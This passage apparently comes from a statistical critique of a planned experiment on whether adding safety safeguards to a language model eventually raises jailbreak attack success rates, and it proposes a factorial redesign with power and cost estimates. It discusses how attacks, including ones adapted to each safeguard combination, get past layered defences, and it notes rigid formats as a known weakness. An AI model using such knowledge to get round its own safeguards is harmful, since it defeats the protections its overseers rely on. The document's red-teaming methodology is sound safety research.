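It also doesn't test for a turning point. Five falls in a row would give the lowest possible p-value, even though they would contradict the hypothesis. Three falls followed by two rises, the pattern the hypothesis predicts, would give a p-value of 1. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but neighboring steps share a level. If one level's measured ASR is too high by chance, the step before it is more likely to be a rise and the step after it a fall.

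The rule for interpreting the curves has the opposite problem. Failure-First would count the weak form of the hypothesis as supported if the ASR fails to fall steadily for at least one kind of attack, and the strong form as refuted only if the ASR falls at every step for all of them. If the interventions did nothing, the chance of five steadily falling curves would be about one in 190 trillion. If every intervention truly lowered the ASR by 5 points, the measured ASR would still almost certainly rise in at least one of the 25 steps, which would count as support for the weak form.

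The ASR is likely to rise at some point on the ladder for reasons unrelated to conflicts between safeguards. Supervised fine-tuning at the first step only teaches the model to follow instructions, which could make it better at answering harmful requests. The format instructions at the fourth step could also raise the ASR, because rigid formats are a known weakness. The last step adds a blocking filter, which can't raise the ASR on a fixed set of responses. The ASR might therefore go up, down, down, up and down over the five steps without any harmful interaction between safeguards.

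Failure-First plans for some of these difficulties by using harmless requests to check the model's ability at each level and having people check at least 10% of the grades. But 10% is only 15 responses per level, too few to tell whether the judge's error rate changes between levels. Combining the five kinds of attack gives 150 runs per level, enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% only about half the time.

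### A better version

A stronger experiment could use four safeguards: safety training, a safety system prompt, a step that paraphrases requests and a filter on responses. The evaluator would test all 16 combinations on an open model that can answer harmful requests and has had little safety training. Versions without the safety training would receive the same amount of training on harmless examples, so that the comparison measures the effect of the safety data and not of extra training. Only one safeguard involves training, so the evaluator would not need to vary the order of training stages.

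| | Failure-First's plan | Redesigned experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | One ladder, including two steps that aren't safeguards | All 16 combinations of four safeguards |
| Training runs | No repeats planned | Five seeds with safety training and five with harmless training |
| Requests | 30 runs per kind of attack at each level | The same 300 harmful and 200 harmless requests throughout |
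| Attacks | Standard set | Fixed prompts, plus attacks adapted to each combination |
| Human labels | At least 15 responses per level | 200 responses from each combination that can change the wording |
| Main test | Sign test on five steps | A significant fall followed by a significant rise |
| Responses | 900 | 136,000 |
| Cost of responses | $54 | $8,160 |

Each of the ten trained models runs with all eight combinations of the other three safeguards, which takes 24,000 responses to the harmful requests and 16,000 to the harmless ones. Adapted attacks with 20 queries per harmful request add another 96,000 for the 16 combinations, if the evaluator divides the requests among the training seeds. The total excludes the costs of training and human labels. Running the filter on stored responses would save $1,200, but the filter would have to be active during the adapted attacks so that the attacker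 could respond to it.

The main outcome would be the average ASR on fixed prompts for each number of safeguards, from zero to four. With only five levels, the evaluator doesn't need to fit a curve. A turning point could come at one, two or three safeguards, and for each candidate the evaluator would run two one-sided tests:

1. Is the ASR significantly lower at the candidate than with no safeguards?
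2. Is the ASR significantly higher with all four safeguards than at the candidate?

Both tests must be positive to show a turning point. This requirement makes a false positive less likely, so running two tests needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing among three candidates does need one, so the threshold for each test is 5% divided by three, or about 1.7%. With 300 requests and a correlation of 0.5 between levels, the second test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of seven or eight points. Detecting a smaller rise would require more requests.

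Passing both tests would show that the average ASR falls and then rises, but not why. The evaluator should also report the effect of each safeguard alone and of all 32 possible additions, with Holm's correction. Those results would show whether a rise comes from one safeguard that raises the ASR even by itself or from a conflict between safeguards. The evaluator should report the results of the same tests on adapted attacks, and the over-refusal rate for every combination, as separate outcomes.

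Failing to find a rise would not by itself refute the hypothesis. The evaluator should report the largest rise consistent with the data, as Kaplan does for results that show no change. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the fourth safeguard runs from a 6-point fall to a 2-point rise. An average rise of more than 2 points would then be unlikely for these safeguards on this model, but the experiment would provide no evidence about a seventh safeguard.

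An evaluator with a small budget would learn more from testing one pair of interventions suspected of interacting, with enough trials to detect the effect, than from adding many interventions one at a time with 30 runs at each step. If trials are independent and cost six cents each, detecting a 13-point interaction like the one between A and B would cost about $94. Confirming the 3-point rise from adding B to A would cost about $410.
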